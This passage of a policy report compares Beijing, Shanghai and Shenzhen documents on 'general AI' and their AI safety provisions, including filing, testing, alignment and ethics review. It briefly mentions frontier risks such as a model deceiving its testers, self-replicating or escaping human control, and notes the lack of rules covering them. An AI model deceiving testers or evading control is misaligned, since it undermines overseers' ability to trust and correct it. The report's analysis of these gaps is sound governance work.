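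The institute has since become part of a larger network. According to *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a profile of Zhu on the World Robot Conference's website, Zhu set up special general AI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023, BIGAI and Peking University founded a national laboratory for general AI, and Zhu began a training programme for researchers, supported by the education ministry. In 2024, the institute unveiled Tong Tong, an AI system in the form of a little girl, as the world's first "general intelligent person". The city government mentioned Tong Tong in its 2024 work report, which is probably the clearest sign that Beijing's leaders value the stronger idea, or at least the publicity it brings.

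Zhu rejects the technology that most of Beijing's general AI package subsidises. In a *Science* article that BIGAI reprinted as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, Zhu compares calling today's popular AI models intelligent to calling a phone "smart". Zhu helped pioneer the data-driven approach, building a large collection of labelled images in 2005, but came to believe that more data would not be enough. Zhu thinks more human-like AI needs a cognitive framework that imitates the brain's top-down processes. Other Chinese scientists share these doubts about large language models, and Hannas and colleagues have studied those doubts.

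The city also backs the other approach. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, built some of China's first very large language models, and Heide names it among the advanced institutes that Beijing hosts. Beijing would have less reason to support both institutes if it were sure of the route to AGI. Officials may be hedging, or they may care more about having leading laboratories in the city than about which of them is right.

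Robots are a third route. The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's draft city plan for 2025–2027, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划*, opens by describing embodied intelligence as an important technical path to general AI. The rest of the draft is about the robot industry. Its goals for 2027 include at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale uses and total output of more than 10,000 machines. The final plan, which the city released on 28 February 2025, kept those figures and added a goal of at least 100 breakthroughs in key technologies, according to ijiwei, a Chinese technology news site. No target concerns how general the robots' intelligence should be.

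In the drafting note that accompanied the plan, the officials wrote that embodied systems still needed systematic work before intelligence would "emerge" from them. They also listed unsettled algorithms, costly hardware and the difficulty of finding commercial uses as obstacles.

Shanghai came closest to a programme with AGI in its name. On 18 April 2025 the economy commission opened a competition with its *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), a call for work on "new-generation general AI". In this kind of competition, the government publishes a list of problems and organisations volunteer to solve them. The commission wrote that general AI had entered a new stage, and that five fields were gradually becoming priorities in its development:

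- embodied intelligence, including humanoid robots, dexterous hands and the batteries to run them;
- scientific intelligence, for work such as designing drugs, predicting protein structures and forecasting extreme weather;
- spatial intelligence, which covers perceiving three-dimensional spaces and generating realistic virtual worlds;
- swarm intelligence, in which many agents or drones cooperate;
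- brain-inspired intelligence, including models of dendrites (the branches through which neurons receive signals) and research on "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

Some of this would matter a great deal for AGI. For example, a system that could keep learning without forgetting would remove a serious limitation of current models. But the competition is organised like an industrial programme. Winners had two years to finish, and applicants had to describe on the form their technology's value to industry and its gains in efficiency, precision or energy use, but not how it would make AI more general. The commission promised introductions to partners and customers, and money for especially good projects, but set no amount.

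The translation problem also appears in a smaller research funding programme. NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025) is a notice to the university's staff about grants from the city's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It translates the programme's name, 通用人工智能大模型, as "Large Models for Artificial General Intelligence" in the heading and as "General Artificial Intelligence Large Model" further down. The Chinese allows both the first reading, in which AGI is the purpose of the models, and the second, in which "general AI" only describes their type.

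In October 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission approved 21 projects with 9.75 million yuan in city funding, in *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知*. The total matches the terms NYU Shanghai published, with 500,000 yuan for each of the 18 technical projects and 250,000 for each of the three studies of research policy. Several projects study abilities that AGI would need, such as continual learning and planning long tasks. Others study how to detect AI-generated content or how traditional Chinese medicines act. The projects last a year, and the best could get further funding.

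The programme is very small compared with the city's other AI spending. The budget for compute vouchers is more than sixty times as large. All 21 projects together will receive slightly less than Shenzhen will pay towards a single company's training compute in a year. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory also does this kind of research, with its own funding.

Shenzhen's position on AGI is less clear. Johnson's survey of local AGI initiatives covers Beijing, Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia but includes no example from Shenzhen. The city's grants for advanced AI research may still support work on general intelligence under another name.

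### The case that AGI is a state goal

Johnson argues that AGI has become an explicit goal of the Chinese state, and that the Party has been moving towards it since the 2017 national AI plan, which called for AI with strong powers of generalisation. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted territory. Johnson says local governments then served as test beds, citing BIGAI, competitions in other provinces, and Beijing's 2023 measures, which Johnson calls the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. In August 2025, the State Council's opinions on AI+ set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, which Johnson takes as confirmation that the leadership now sees AGI as essential.

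Johnson's most persuasive argument is that developing applications and pursuing AGI support each other. Applications bring revenue and political legitimacy, while frontier research makes China more self-reliant. Commentators often take the government's interest in factories, hospitals and schools as a sign that it is indifferent to AGI, but Johnson's view is plausible. OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI, and it also sells subscriptions. Beijing's AI+ plan follows the same logic, since its drafters wanted applications to "feed back into large model technology iteration". A long list of applications therefore can't refute Johnson's argument.

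The evidence that AGI is an explicit goal is weaker, and much of it depends on translation. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", which is an ordinary distinction between two kinds of product. Johnson concludes from the meeting that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. None of the passages Johnson quotes from the State Council's AI+ opinions contains the term 通用人工智能, and Johnson describes the capabilities in them as "AGI-adjacent".

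Local examples outside Beijing have a similar problem. In December 2023, Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that hosts large data centres, held a general AI competition for more than 120 companies. Anhui province co-hosted another, with over 300 teams, and offered subsidies to some winners that brought their projects to the province. Both competitions were for applications of general AI, so the organisers must have been using the term in its weaker sense. The competitions look more like attempts to attract business than tests of a route to AGI.

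Shanghai's April 2025 call is better evidence, because some of the research would be relevant to AGI. Johnson links the call to a Politburo study session on AI later that month, and sees both as signs that the Party thought breakthroughs in AGI were attainable. But the commission signed its notice on 17 April and the state news agency reported the session on 26 April, so the notice could not have been a response to the session, although officials in Shanghai may have known about it in advance.

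Johnson also quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, who said that AGI is a certainty and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence. The article treats this as a sign of what the Party-state believes. Wu may well have been sincere, but Alibaba sells computing power, so he also has commercial reasons to say it.

It is hard to know what evidence would count against Johnson's view. Johnson treats officials' use of "general AI" as an explicit commitment to AGI. When Xi does not use the term, Johnson still reads him as supporting AGI, writing that his 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions and calling the 2025 session a tacit endorsement. The article is also inconsistent about when the term appeared, quoting 通用人工智能 from the 2017 national plan but later stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it.

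### The case that applications come first

Beijing's AI+ plan is strong evidence for the opposing view, that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to practical use. It has five flagship projects, in robotics, education, healthcare, culture and transport, and ten pilot fields, which include inspecting power lines, assisting judges, detecting fraud, censoring online content and selling goods through virtual presenters on live streams. The city offered up to 50 million yuan for a major project. The term "general AI" appears only in the cited title of the 2023 measures, not in the plan's goals or project descriptions. Beijing could still be pursuing AGI alongside these applications.

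A city interested only in applications would have little reason to found an institute that rejects the leading technology, or to invite proposals for artificial dendrites. On 29 January 2026, Beijing's people's congress approved the city's five-year plan outline for 2026–2030, *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, which promises early work on several technical routes, including brain-inspired AI and combinations of AI with quantum technology.

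Weaker versions of both readings are more convincing. The cities treat general intelligence as a field of research and want a share of it, but they put most of their effort into products that companies can sell now. Whether officials expect AGI soon is a separate question, and their forecasts are better evidence than their slogans.

### What the plans forecast

AI that could do nearly all intellectual work ought to have some effect on growth, productivity or employment. Beijing's outline has targets for all three:

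| Measure | Recent figure | Target to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the city's economy | 5.2% a year on average, 2021–2025 | 4.5–5% a year |
| Output per worker | 473,000 yuan in 2025 | About 580,000 yuan |
| Urban unemployment | 4.1% in 2025 | Below 5% |
| Residents | 21.8 million in 2025 | No more than 23 million |

The productivity target implies growth of about 4.2% a year (580 ÷ 473 ≈ 1.23 over five years). These are the targets of a large, prosperous city whose growth is slowing slightly. They don't allow for mass job losses or for the much faster growth that AGI might bring.

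Beijing's planners expect a good deal of automation. The city's industry plan for the same period, *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*, has a target of 100 robots for every 10,000 people. If this refers to residents, Beijing would have well over 200,000 robots by 2030. The planners evidently thought this was compatible with steady growth and low unemployment.

The outline also calls for agents, new smart devices and similar products to reach an adoption rate of more than 90% by 2030. The State Council had set the same target for the whole country in its AI+ opinions the previous August. The industry plan repeats the target without explaining how to measure adoption, so a phone with a built-in assistant might count. In principle, a city could reach 90% with 2026 models.

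The industry plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its general goals for 2035 are a more mature industrial system and a larger economy. It promotes "super economic individuals", meaning one-person companies that run on AI. Officials who support such companies must believe that AI can already replace a fair number of employees. They present this as an opportunity for entrepreneurs, and the plan does not forecast job losses.

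Beijing's growth targets are good evidence that the city is not preparing publicly for AGI by 2030, but weaker evidence that nobody in its government expects it. Local officials may be blamed for missing a growth target and rarely suffer for exceeding one, so they have reason to choose a cautious figure. Beijing's outline even says the city should strive for a better result. A Chinese five-year plan would also be an unlikely place to predict mass unemployment, even if officials privately expected it.

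Shanghai's officials also set numerical targets for things they can deliver. After the State Council issued its opinions, the commission that had invited general AI projects in April published a call for AI+ projects, *关于贯彻落实国家“人工智能+”行动组织开展2025年度上海市“人工智能+”行动项目申报工作的通知* (2025). The commission wanted at least 10 public service platforms, 100 breakthroughs in core technology and 200 model applications by the end of 2027. Its preferred term had changed from general AI to AI+ in four months or a little more, along with the national policy.

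### From general AI to agents

The term "general AI" was at its most prominent in 2023. Since then it has become less common in the cities' industrial plans, but it survives in their research programmes:

| Date | Document | Main terms for the technology | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing general AI measures | General AI, large models | Beijing Municipal Government |
| July 2024 | Beijing AI+ plan | Large models, AI+ | Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform |
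| April 2025 | Shanghai research competition | New-generation general AI | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization |
| After August 2025 | Shanghai AI+ project call | AI+, agents, smart devices | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization |
| October 2025 | Shanghai basic research grants | General AI large models | Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission |
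| January 2026 | Beijing outline for 2026–2030 | Foundation models, general-purpose agents | City of Beijing |
| July 2026 | Beijing agent measures | Agents, tokens, one-person companies | Beijing Municipal Government |

The change makes sense if officials used "general AI" to mean large models in 2023. By 2024 most people called them large models, so officials no longer needed the broader name, and it could go back to meaning something more distant. Shanghai's 2025 documents roughly fit this pattern, although the economy commission also used "general AI" for fields that companies could sell into within two years.

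The term still appears in some economic policy. In April 2026, a Shanghai government plan for the digital economy called for faster development of a "new generation of general artificial intelligence", according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026). The plan lists the phrase alongside intelligent software and intelligent computing systems, so the officials may have meant little more than better AI.

Beijing now applies the word "general" to agents rather than to intelligence. The industry plan does not contain the term 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence). It instead calls for seizing the lead in "next-generation AI" and building high-performance general-purpose agents (通用智能体). The new term is no less ambiguous. Zhu's institute uses much the same term for systems with human-like cognition, while Chinese companies use it to advertise assistants that can book a trip or put together a spreadsheet.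 In the plan, the phrase appears next to the 90% adoption target, which suggests that it refers to products.

The July 2026 measures are even more commercial. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's summary, they promote research on foundation models and on the "harness layer", the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of a task. The city also supports a "token economy", in which companies sell a model's output by the unit, and "token factories" to produce that output. It also favours businesses that sell the use of an agent or charge only for the result. All of this assumes that agents will become much more capable and common, but an official could support every measure whether they expected AGI in two years or in fifty.

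### How much a city document can reveal

City officials have reasons to write about general AI whether or not they expect it to be built. One is deference to the central leadership. The Politburo's phrase in 2023 and the State Council's 90% target in 2026 mainly show what that leadership wanted.

Money is another reason to use the term "general AI". In the draft plan for embodied intelligence, Beijing's officials promised to seek national projects for the city, and an important technical path to general AI makes a stronger pitch to a ministry than a robot factory does. Companies have the same incentive. To enter Shanghai's 2025 competition, a maker of drone swarms had to tick one of five boxes under the heading "new-generation general AI", regardless of its views on AGI.

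Fashion also affects the use of the term. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held their general AI competitions within a year of the Politburo's statement, when the term was new and prominent. Liu's complaint about exaggerated promotion would apply to some of these events. By 2026, cities that wanted to look modern wrote about agents and tokens instead.

A city government also doesn't have a single opinion about AGI. Four commissions and administrative bodies signed Beijing's AI+ plan, and they assigned its projects to institutions ranging from the education commission to the high court. A science official who hopes for AGI and a finance official who has never thought about it can approve the same sentence, and the vagueness of "general AI" probably makes it easier for them to agree.

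Decisions officials made before the term became fashionable are more informative. Beijing backed Zhu's institute in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, when there was much less to gain from using the name. Some officials must have thought research on general intelligence was worth funding, though they may not have expected it to succeed soon. Beijing's industry plan for 2026–2030 also supports basic research on fusion power, and it gives no target date for fusion or general AI.

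## What safety provisions do the documents contain?

The city packages regularly include safety provisions, but only a few. The last four of Beijing's 21 general AI measures cover supervision, data security and ethics, and an earlier one covers model testing. Shanghai's 2023 package addresses safety in two of its 11 measures and in a line about public purchasing. Shenzhen's strictest rules come from its 2022 AI regulation, which predates ChatGPT.

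Most of the 2023 clauses help companies comply with national rules on what a chatbot may generate. Very few concern frontier AI risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

### The meaning of *anquan*

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on severe AI risks, explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) can mean preventing harm from AI, such as accidents and misuse, or protecting AI systems from attack. Officials also use the word in 内容安全 ("content security"), which in practice means keeping forbidden material offline.

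This range is lost in English versions, which use either "security" or "safety". The Beijing Municipal Government promised help with "security assessment" in its general AI measures, but translated the same procedure as "safety assessments" in the companion implementation plan. An English reader might expect the first to check for hacking and the second for dangerous behaviour. Regulators mostly check for banned content, which neither translation suggests.

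*Anquan* can have an even broader meaning. Concordia AI quotes Yin Hejun, the science minister, endorsing the idea that "development is the greatest security". On that view, a subsidy for faster chips also contributes to *anquan*, so the word's appearance in a city plan is poor evidence that officials were worried about losing control of AI. It is more useful to know which office is responsible for *anquan* and what that office checks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the national internet regulator, listed three misuses of AI in August 2024: leaks of personal information, false information and breaches of intellectual property.

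### Security assessment and algorithm filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. They apply two older procedures, security assessment and algorithm filing, to generative services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". That phrase comes from 2018 rules for services such as blogs, chat groups and live streams. It covers almost any public chatbot in China, since people can ask a chatbot about politics.

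Algorithm filing is a kind of registration in which a company tells the regulator what its service does and what type of algorithm it uses, and adds a self-assessment. In the more thorough security assessment, a company tests its training data, its model's answers and its safeguards, then submits the results to the cyberspace office of its province or city, which reviews them before the national regulator does. People often call the whole process "filing". According to Concordia, companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 deep synthesis algorithms (which generate or alter text, images, sound or video) by March 2024.

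Companies follow a technical standard when they prepare the assessment. The February 2024 version requires at least 2,000 questions to test a model's output. Testers sample 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every question about Chinese history.

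These tests barely cover frontier AI risks. Concordia found that the standard mentions "long-term" dangers, including deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, but contains no concrete measures against them. A model that avoids banned political topics could pass even if it were very good at designing pathogens.

The rules also do not cover research and development or services that are not for the public, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing it. This makes sense for rules about public opinion, because nobody outside the company sees the output, but it leaves a serious gap for frontier risks. Employees could misuse a model, or the model could cause damage on its own, before release.

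The April 2023 draft was stricter. It required generated content to be true and accurate, and it required companies to fine-tune a model again within three months of reports that it had produced banned content. Regulators had dropped both requirements by July, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. Concordia also argued that the existing registry and assessments could later help regulators manage extreme risks. This is plausible because regulators already know who provides the main public models and could add tests to a procedure that companies must already complete.

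### Why a city can help but not waive

National regulators write these rules and decide which services complete the process. City policy measures rank below the rules, so Shanghai officials cannot exempt local companies from them. Shenzhen has slightly more freedom because it is a special economic zone and can adapt some national laws to local conditions, but its 2022 regulation contains no exemption from the national procedures.

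City officials can make the process easier, however. Since the local cyberspace office sees an application first, it can tell a company what reviewers are likely to reject. It also handles a simpler registration for products that use another company's filed model. Officials promised this kind of help in Beijing's measure 19 and Shanghai's measure 10. It may especially help a small company that has no compliance department and can't take on customers until the process is finished.

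The Beijing sub-centre's 2025 draft would also pay companies for newly completing filings that national rules already require. A company could receive up to 1 million yuan for filing a generative AI service and up to 200,000 yuan for a deep synthesis algorithm, provided that the product is in use and working well.

Beijing's companion plan addresses safety assessments and algorithm filing, which were already mandatory for covered companies. In the Chinese draft, officials described how they would carry out these requirements, writing that they would do the assessment work well and push ahead with filing. The English version is misleading because it promises to "encourage the filing of safety assessments and algorithms", as if both were optional.

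### Beijing: testing, alignment and ethics

In measure 9, Beijing officials planned benchmarks, automated tools and an open platform for evaluating large models. Heide reports that they wanted independent, non-profit bodies to create the benchmarks, which would reduce the risk of developers scoring their own models too generously. But benchmarks can test capabilities, such as writing code, as well as safety, such as whether a model helps criminals. The official English version of the measure does not mention safety and groups it with the measures on large-model technology, so officials may mainly have wanted to know which models performed best.

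The clause closest to frontier AI safety is on aligning models with human intent (人类意图对齐), which the English version omits. Alignment means training a model to do what people want, and Heide calls such work a critical part of safety research at some leading developers. Failure usually meant an unhelpful or offensive answer from a chatbot in 2023, but it might be disastrous in a future system that could act on its own for months.

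The phrase most likely belongs to measure 7, on algorithms for large models, because the English summary of that measure covers related training and tuning methods. Alignment would then be one of several techniques for improving a product. Developers used the same training to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so a city could support it without being concerned about loss of control. The clause promotes research that matters for safety but does not require developers to use the results.

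Searching for 对齐, the Chinese word for alignment, can make the city seem more interested in safety than it is. In the draft companion plan, officials used the word for "multimodal semantic alignment", which has no particular connection with safety. It means matching different kinds of data, such as a picture and the words that describe it.

The companion plan also has a task on trustworthy AI. The draft supports research on stability, explainability, fairness and safety, along with privacy and cryptography for sensitive data. It also calls for a way to grade how trustworthy AI systems are. The final plan kept the four research aims and the grading. Such research could help with frontier risks, because people can control a system more easily if they understand how it works. But officials set no minimum grade for releasing a model.

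Measure 20 calls for clearer responsibilities and stronger management in network security, data security and personal information. National data laws already required this in much more detail. Measure 21 promises a public platform for research ethics and training in how to review projects.

In the companion plan, Beijing proposed exploring a second ethics review, by outside experts, for research that carries high ethical risk. Normally, a university's or company's own ethics committee reviews its research. A second check is a sensible precaution, because a committee may hesitate to block a project that its own institution badly wants. The national ethics review rules of September 2023 list the kinds of research that need such a check, including algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where health or safety is at risk. The second category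 is fairly close to a concern about frontier AI, though it would also include an ordinary medical device with enough autonomy.

### Shanghai: tests without a pass mark

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and its partner agencies planned a national-level testing centre in measure 2 of their 2023 package. The centre would test large models for performance, safety, ethics and compatibility with other software and hardware. The agencies also promised to support local organisations that lead or join the drafting of national standards. Beijing's measure on evaluation does not name both safety and ethics as subjects of testing.

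Developers do not have to use the centre, but state purchasing favours tested models, which gives them a commercial reason to. A developer may accept a few weeks of testing to win an important customer such as a hospital or state-owned bank.

To qualify for the preference, a model only needs to have been "tested and assessed" (经测试评估). The measures set no minimum score, so a model that performed badly on ethics would still meet this requirement. Officials could fix this weakness by publishing a pass mark or letting buyers see the results, but the measures provide for neither.

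### Shenzhen: duties in a regulation

The 2022 regulation from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee matters more for safety than the city's 2023 action plan because companies have to obey it. It covers all AI, so it applies to large models although it predates ChatGPT.

Article 66 divides AI applications by risk. Officials must regulate high-risk applications through prior assessment and risk warnings. For medium- and low-risk applications, companies disclose information in advance and officials follow up later. The article does not define the risk levels and leaves the city government to write separate rules on them, so a company cannot tell from the regulation alone whether a medical chatbot, for example, is high-risk.

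Article 72 requires organisations and individuals that research or use AI to review their products and services for possible harm to national interests, public safety, commercial order and personal rights. Public safety is broad enough to include help with a biological weapon. Article 69 requires companies to make ethics and safety rules part of their professional standards and staff training. Under article 71, providers must explain their algorithms in terms the public can understand when the algorithms are used in public decisions or in businesses that affect the public interest.

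The regulation also bans companies from endangering national security, invading privacy, harming users' physical or mental health, or discriminating by race, sex, nationality, ethnicity or religion. They may not use an algorithm to charge a loyal customer more because it predicts that the customer will pay. Most of these bans address harms already familiar from apps and online shops.

The regulation's penalty clause covers its bans but not the duty to carry out a risk review. The clause applies to violations of "the preceding paragraph", which contains the bans, and the review duty is in the paragraph before that. A company that skips its review might still break the catch-all ban on violating laws and ethics rules, but the regulation sets no separate fine for skipping it. Even for the bans, the regulation refers to penalties in existing laws on national security, personal information and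 consumer rights.

Article 67 also requires the city's science department to organise studies of how AI affects jobs, income, behaviour and fairness. Another department must monitor AI's development so that the city can adjust its policies. Article 36 requires the city to promote platforms that test safety and reliability and assess ethical risks, though companies do not have to use them. An ethics committee is meant to write guidance and oversee how companies follow it.

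### Lighter supervision in the zones

All three cities want to try looser forms of supervision. In measure 18, Beijing promised to pilot "tolerant and prudent" supervision in key parts of the Zhongguancun demonstration zone. Shanghai's measure 10 ends with a single sentence about exploring new ways to supervise AI in the city's clusters. Neither Beijing nor Shanghai named a rule it would relax.

Shenzhen's regulation is more specific. Article 44 allows trials of low-risk products that meet advanced international standards but have no Chinese standard yet, except in fields that involve national security, the public interest or personal safety. The article could cover a new kind of office assistant but probably not a surgical robot.

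The 2024 AI+ plan from the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform and its partners mentions a "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators watch a company try out something that ordinary rules might discourage or forbid. The same sentence mentions sorting data by type and sensitivity, so officials were probably thinking more about data use than about dangerous model behaviour.

A sandbox can improve safety if regulators learn from failures while few people are exposed to them, but it can also amount to less inspection. The outcome depends on who can join, what they must report and when officials can end the trial, and the plan does not specify any of these. A company that opens a chatbot to the public still has to complete the national procedures, whatever a zone allows.

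### Which risks the clauses address

The main concern of each provision is easier to see when they are side by side:

| Provision | Main concern | Connection with frontier AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing measure 7, alignment research | Model behaviour | Closest of the 2023 clauses, but probably about tuning |
| Beijing measure 9, evaluation | Model performance | Possible, if testers choose to look |
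| Beijing measure 18, trial supervision | Room for new products | None stated |
| Beijing measure 19 and Shanghai measure 10, filing | Content | Very little |
| Beijing measure 20, network security | Data | Could help prevent theft of a model |
| Beijing measure 21, research ethics | Ethics | Indirect |
| Beijing plan task 3, trustworthy AI | Reliability, fairness and privacy | Useful research, no required level |
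| Beijing plan task 16, second ethics review | Ethics | Possible for highly autonomous systems |
| Shanghai measure 2, test centre | Performance, safety and ethics | Possible, if testers choose to look |
| Shenzhen article 66, risk levels | Harm from particular uses | Possible, once officials define high risk |
| Shenzhen article 72, reviews and bans | Security, privacy and consumer rights | Broad enough to include severe harm |

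Concordia sorts local safety provisions into seven types, from alignment to the marking of AI output. Its 2024 comparison covers provincial-level governments, so it includes Guangdong instead of Shenzhen. The next table applies the same types to the three cities, using Beijing's two 2023 documents, Shanghai's 2023 measures and Shenzhen's 2022 regulation. A "duty" is something officials or companies must do, a "service" is help that companies may use, and an "aspiration" is a promise to encourage, explore or study something.

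| Type of measure | Beijing | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Aspiration: research on human intent | None | None |
| Early warning | Aspiration: study social and ethical risks in advance (draft plan) | None | Duty on officials: warnings for high-risk uses |
| International cooperation | Aspiration: take part in global AI governance (draft plan) | Aspiration: exchanges on large models in the Lingang zone | Aspiration: exchanges with foreign standards bodies |
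| Supervision before release | Service: help with national filing | Service: help with national filing | Duty on officials: assess high-risk uses in advance |
| Ethics | Service: platform and training; aspiration: second review of high-risk research | Service: ethics tests | Duty on companies: staff training and product reviews |
| Safety or security testing | Service: evaluation platform | Service: test centre | Service: testing platforms |
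| Marking AI output | None | None | None |

Only one provision in the table places a duty on companies, and it comes from the 2022 regulation. The "none" for marking is less certain for Beijing than for Shanghai or Shenzhen, because Beijing's entry comes from a shortened official English version and the other two come from full Chinese texts. The entries for international cooperation rest on a generous reading. Shanghai's clause encourages exchanges about large models without mentioning safety, so it could cover events unrelated to safety, such as a trade fair.

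### What the cities left out

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra precautions begin. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its security once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Neither Shanghai's measures nor Shenzhen's regulation contains a capability threshold, and neither do the English versions of Beijing's two documents. Shenzhen's risk levels depend on how and where people use AI, so a very powerful general model has no fixed risk level.

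The texts also set no conditions for stopping the training or release of a model. The nearest national rule, in the interim measures, requires a provider that finds illegal content in its model's output to stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The city documents contain no similar instruction for a company that discovers its model deceiving its testers.

Shenzhen encourages people to report companies that break AI laws or ethics rules. This provision could help whistleblowers, but it doesn't require companies to report their own accidents. Shanghai's measures have no reporting clause. Without regular reports, officials may not learn of a failure at one company until another company has repeated it.

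Cities can add safety requirements most easily through subsidies, because companies want the money and officials can refuse to pay. The subsidy vouchers have few safety-related conditions, and these mostly reinforce the existing system for content and data. For example, Shenzhen's vouchers require models to be filed nationally, and Shanghai's require data buyers to make a national security pledge. Shanghai's 2023 measures do not mention tests for dangerous abilities among the terms of their compute subsidies.

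Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model that is unusually good at virology and uses it only in its own laboratory. The national rules on services offered to the public would not apply, and using the city's test centre is voluntary. The company could qualify for cheaper compute without anyone checking whether the model could help design a pathogen. National rules on biological research and ethics might still apply, depending on the work. In Shenzhen, the company would have a stronger duty to review risks to public safety, but that duty covers "products and services", which may not include an internal model.

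Chinese experts were already discussing stronger rules when Shanghai issued its measures in October 2023. In August, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published a model AI law, an unofficial draft that would require government permits for some risky systems. According to Concordia's newsletter, companies would also have to report safety incidents, and providers of systems on the restricted list would have to ensure that people could take over at any time. Shanghai could not have created a national permit system alone, but it could have required incident reports from companies that accepted its subsidies.

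These omissions are unsurprising because officials wrote the documents to promote an industry. A food subsidy scheme, for example, usually leaves hygiene rules to a separate code. But the cities could not leave frontier AI risks to a national code in 2023, because China did not have one.

### After 2023

Beijing's 2024 AI+ plan includes a censorship project that is more forceful than the safety provisions in the 2023 measures. The city's cyberspace office and police were to build a large-model platform to review text, images, sound and video on a huge scale, cutting labour costs and helping internet companies meet security requirements. Officials had wanted to check the output of large models in 2023, and now also wanted to use the models to check what people posted.

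Drafts from 2025 added services and rewards. Zhongguancun Science City's draft measures proposed support for national-level platforms to evaluate models and work on safety and ethics. This goes somewhat beyond the 2023 wording, which promised an evaluation platform and an ethics platform but nothing specifically on safety. The sub-centre's draft proposed the payments for filing. Neither provision would require developers to take tests that were not already mandatory.

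Safety was not prominent in Shenzhen's 2024 action plan, at least as the city presented it. Shenzhen Daily listed the plan's focus areas as innovation, smart products, applications and connected vehicles. This is only weak evidence that the safety wording became softer, because a newspaper summary can easily leave out a clause.

In its outline for 2026–2030, Beijing's city government promises to pay more attention to balancing development and *anquan* (safety or security). The chapter on preventing risks in key areas covers the "safe development of emerging fields" alongside economic security. But none of the outline's 29 main targets is about AI safety. The three listed under "safety and stability" cover deaths in workplace accidents, deaths in fires, and the quality of food and medicine. City officials have long measured these, but there is no agreed measure of a large model's safety.

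### Do local clauses foreshadow national policy?

Concordia thinks the local provisions could foreshadow national ones, because China often tries out policies locally first. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng makes the same argument in the talk *AI Policy in China*. China has done this in other fields, including with the special economic zones. If it does the same with AI, a modest clause in a Beijing plan deserves more attention than its legal force alone would warrant.

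The safety clauses could also be boilerplate. Beijing's draft plan and Shanghai's measures use nearly the same words for services that affect public opinion, then make the same promises of regular contact, guidance, assessment and filing. Officials may have added the clauses because the Politburo had asked for attention to risk, and because a plan without them would look incomplete.

The order of events can help to separate the two explanations. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, gives dates for most of the national rules in this comparison:

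| Subject | City provision | National document | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Beijing, May 2023; Shanghai, October 2023 | Algorithm rules, December 2021 | National |
| Second review of high-risk research | Beijing, May 2023 | Draft rules, April 2023; final rules, September 2023 | National draft |
| Help for companies with ethics reviews | Beijing, May 2023 | AI ethics rules, April 2026 | Beijing, perhaps |
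| Marking AI output | None in the three cities' texts above | Draft rules, September 2024; final rules, March 2025 | National |
| AI agents | Beijing, July 2026 | National opinions, May 2026 | National |

Help with ethics reviews is the best evidence for Concordia's view. The national AI ethics rules combine requirements with support for companies. They date from 2 April 2026, according to b2fxxx (2026), a blog that reproduces them in machine translation. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes expert reassessment as a requirement, and service centres and standard evaluation tools as support. Beijing had proposed similar elements in 2023. However, national guidance on research ethics had already suggested regional review centres in 2022, so Beijing may have been developing an idea from the national government.

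On this evidence, the cities mostly followed national policy on safety, sometimes only a few weeks later. They may have more influence through practical work than through the wording of their plans. Staff at Shanghai's test centre could learn which tests are affordable and hard to cheat, and take those lessons into national standards. Beijing's cyberspace office has handled filings from Baidu, Zhipu and ByteDance, so its reviewers probably know more about where the process fails than the people who write city action plans do.

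National bodies have also paid more attention to frontier risks, without an obvious local model to follow. A national standards body published the third version of its AI safety governance framework in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and AI's role in biological risks. Neither risk is named in Shanghai's 2023 measures, Shenzhen's regulation or the English versions of Beijing's 2023 documents.

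## Which safety bodies have the cities set up, and what can they do?

Beijing and Shanghai have both set up AI safety bodies since 2024, and older laboratories that the two cities support also test models for frontier AI risks. None of these bodies is known to have the power to delay a model's release. The most substantial published tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose main job is to advance research and support the industry.

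### The two laboratories of 2024

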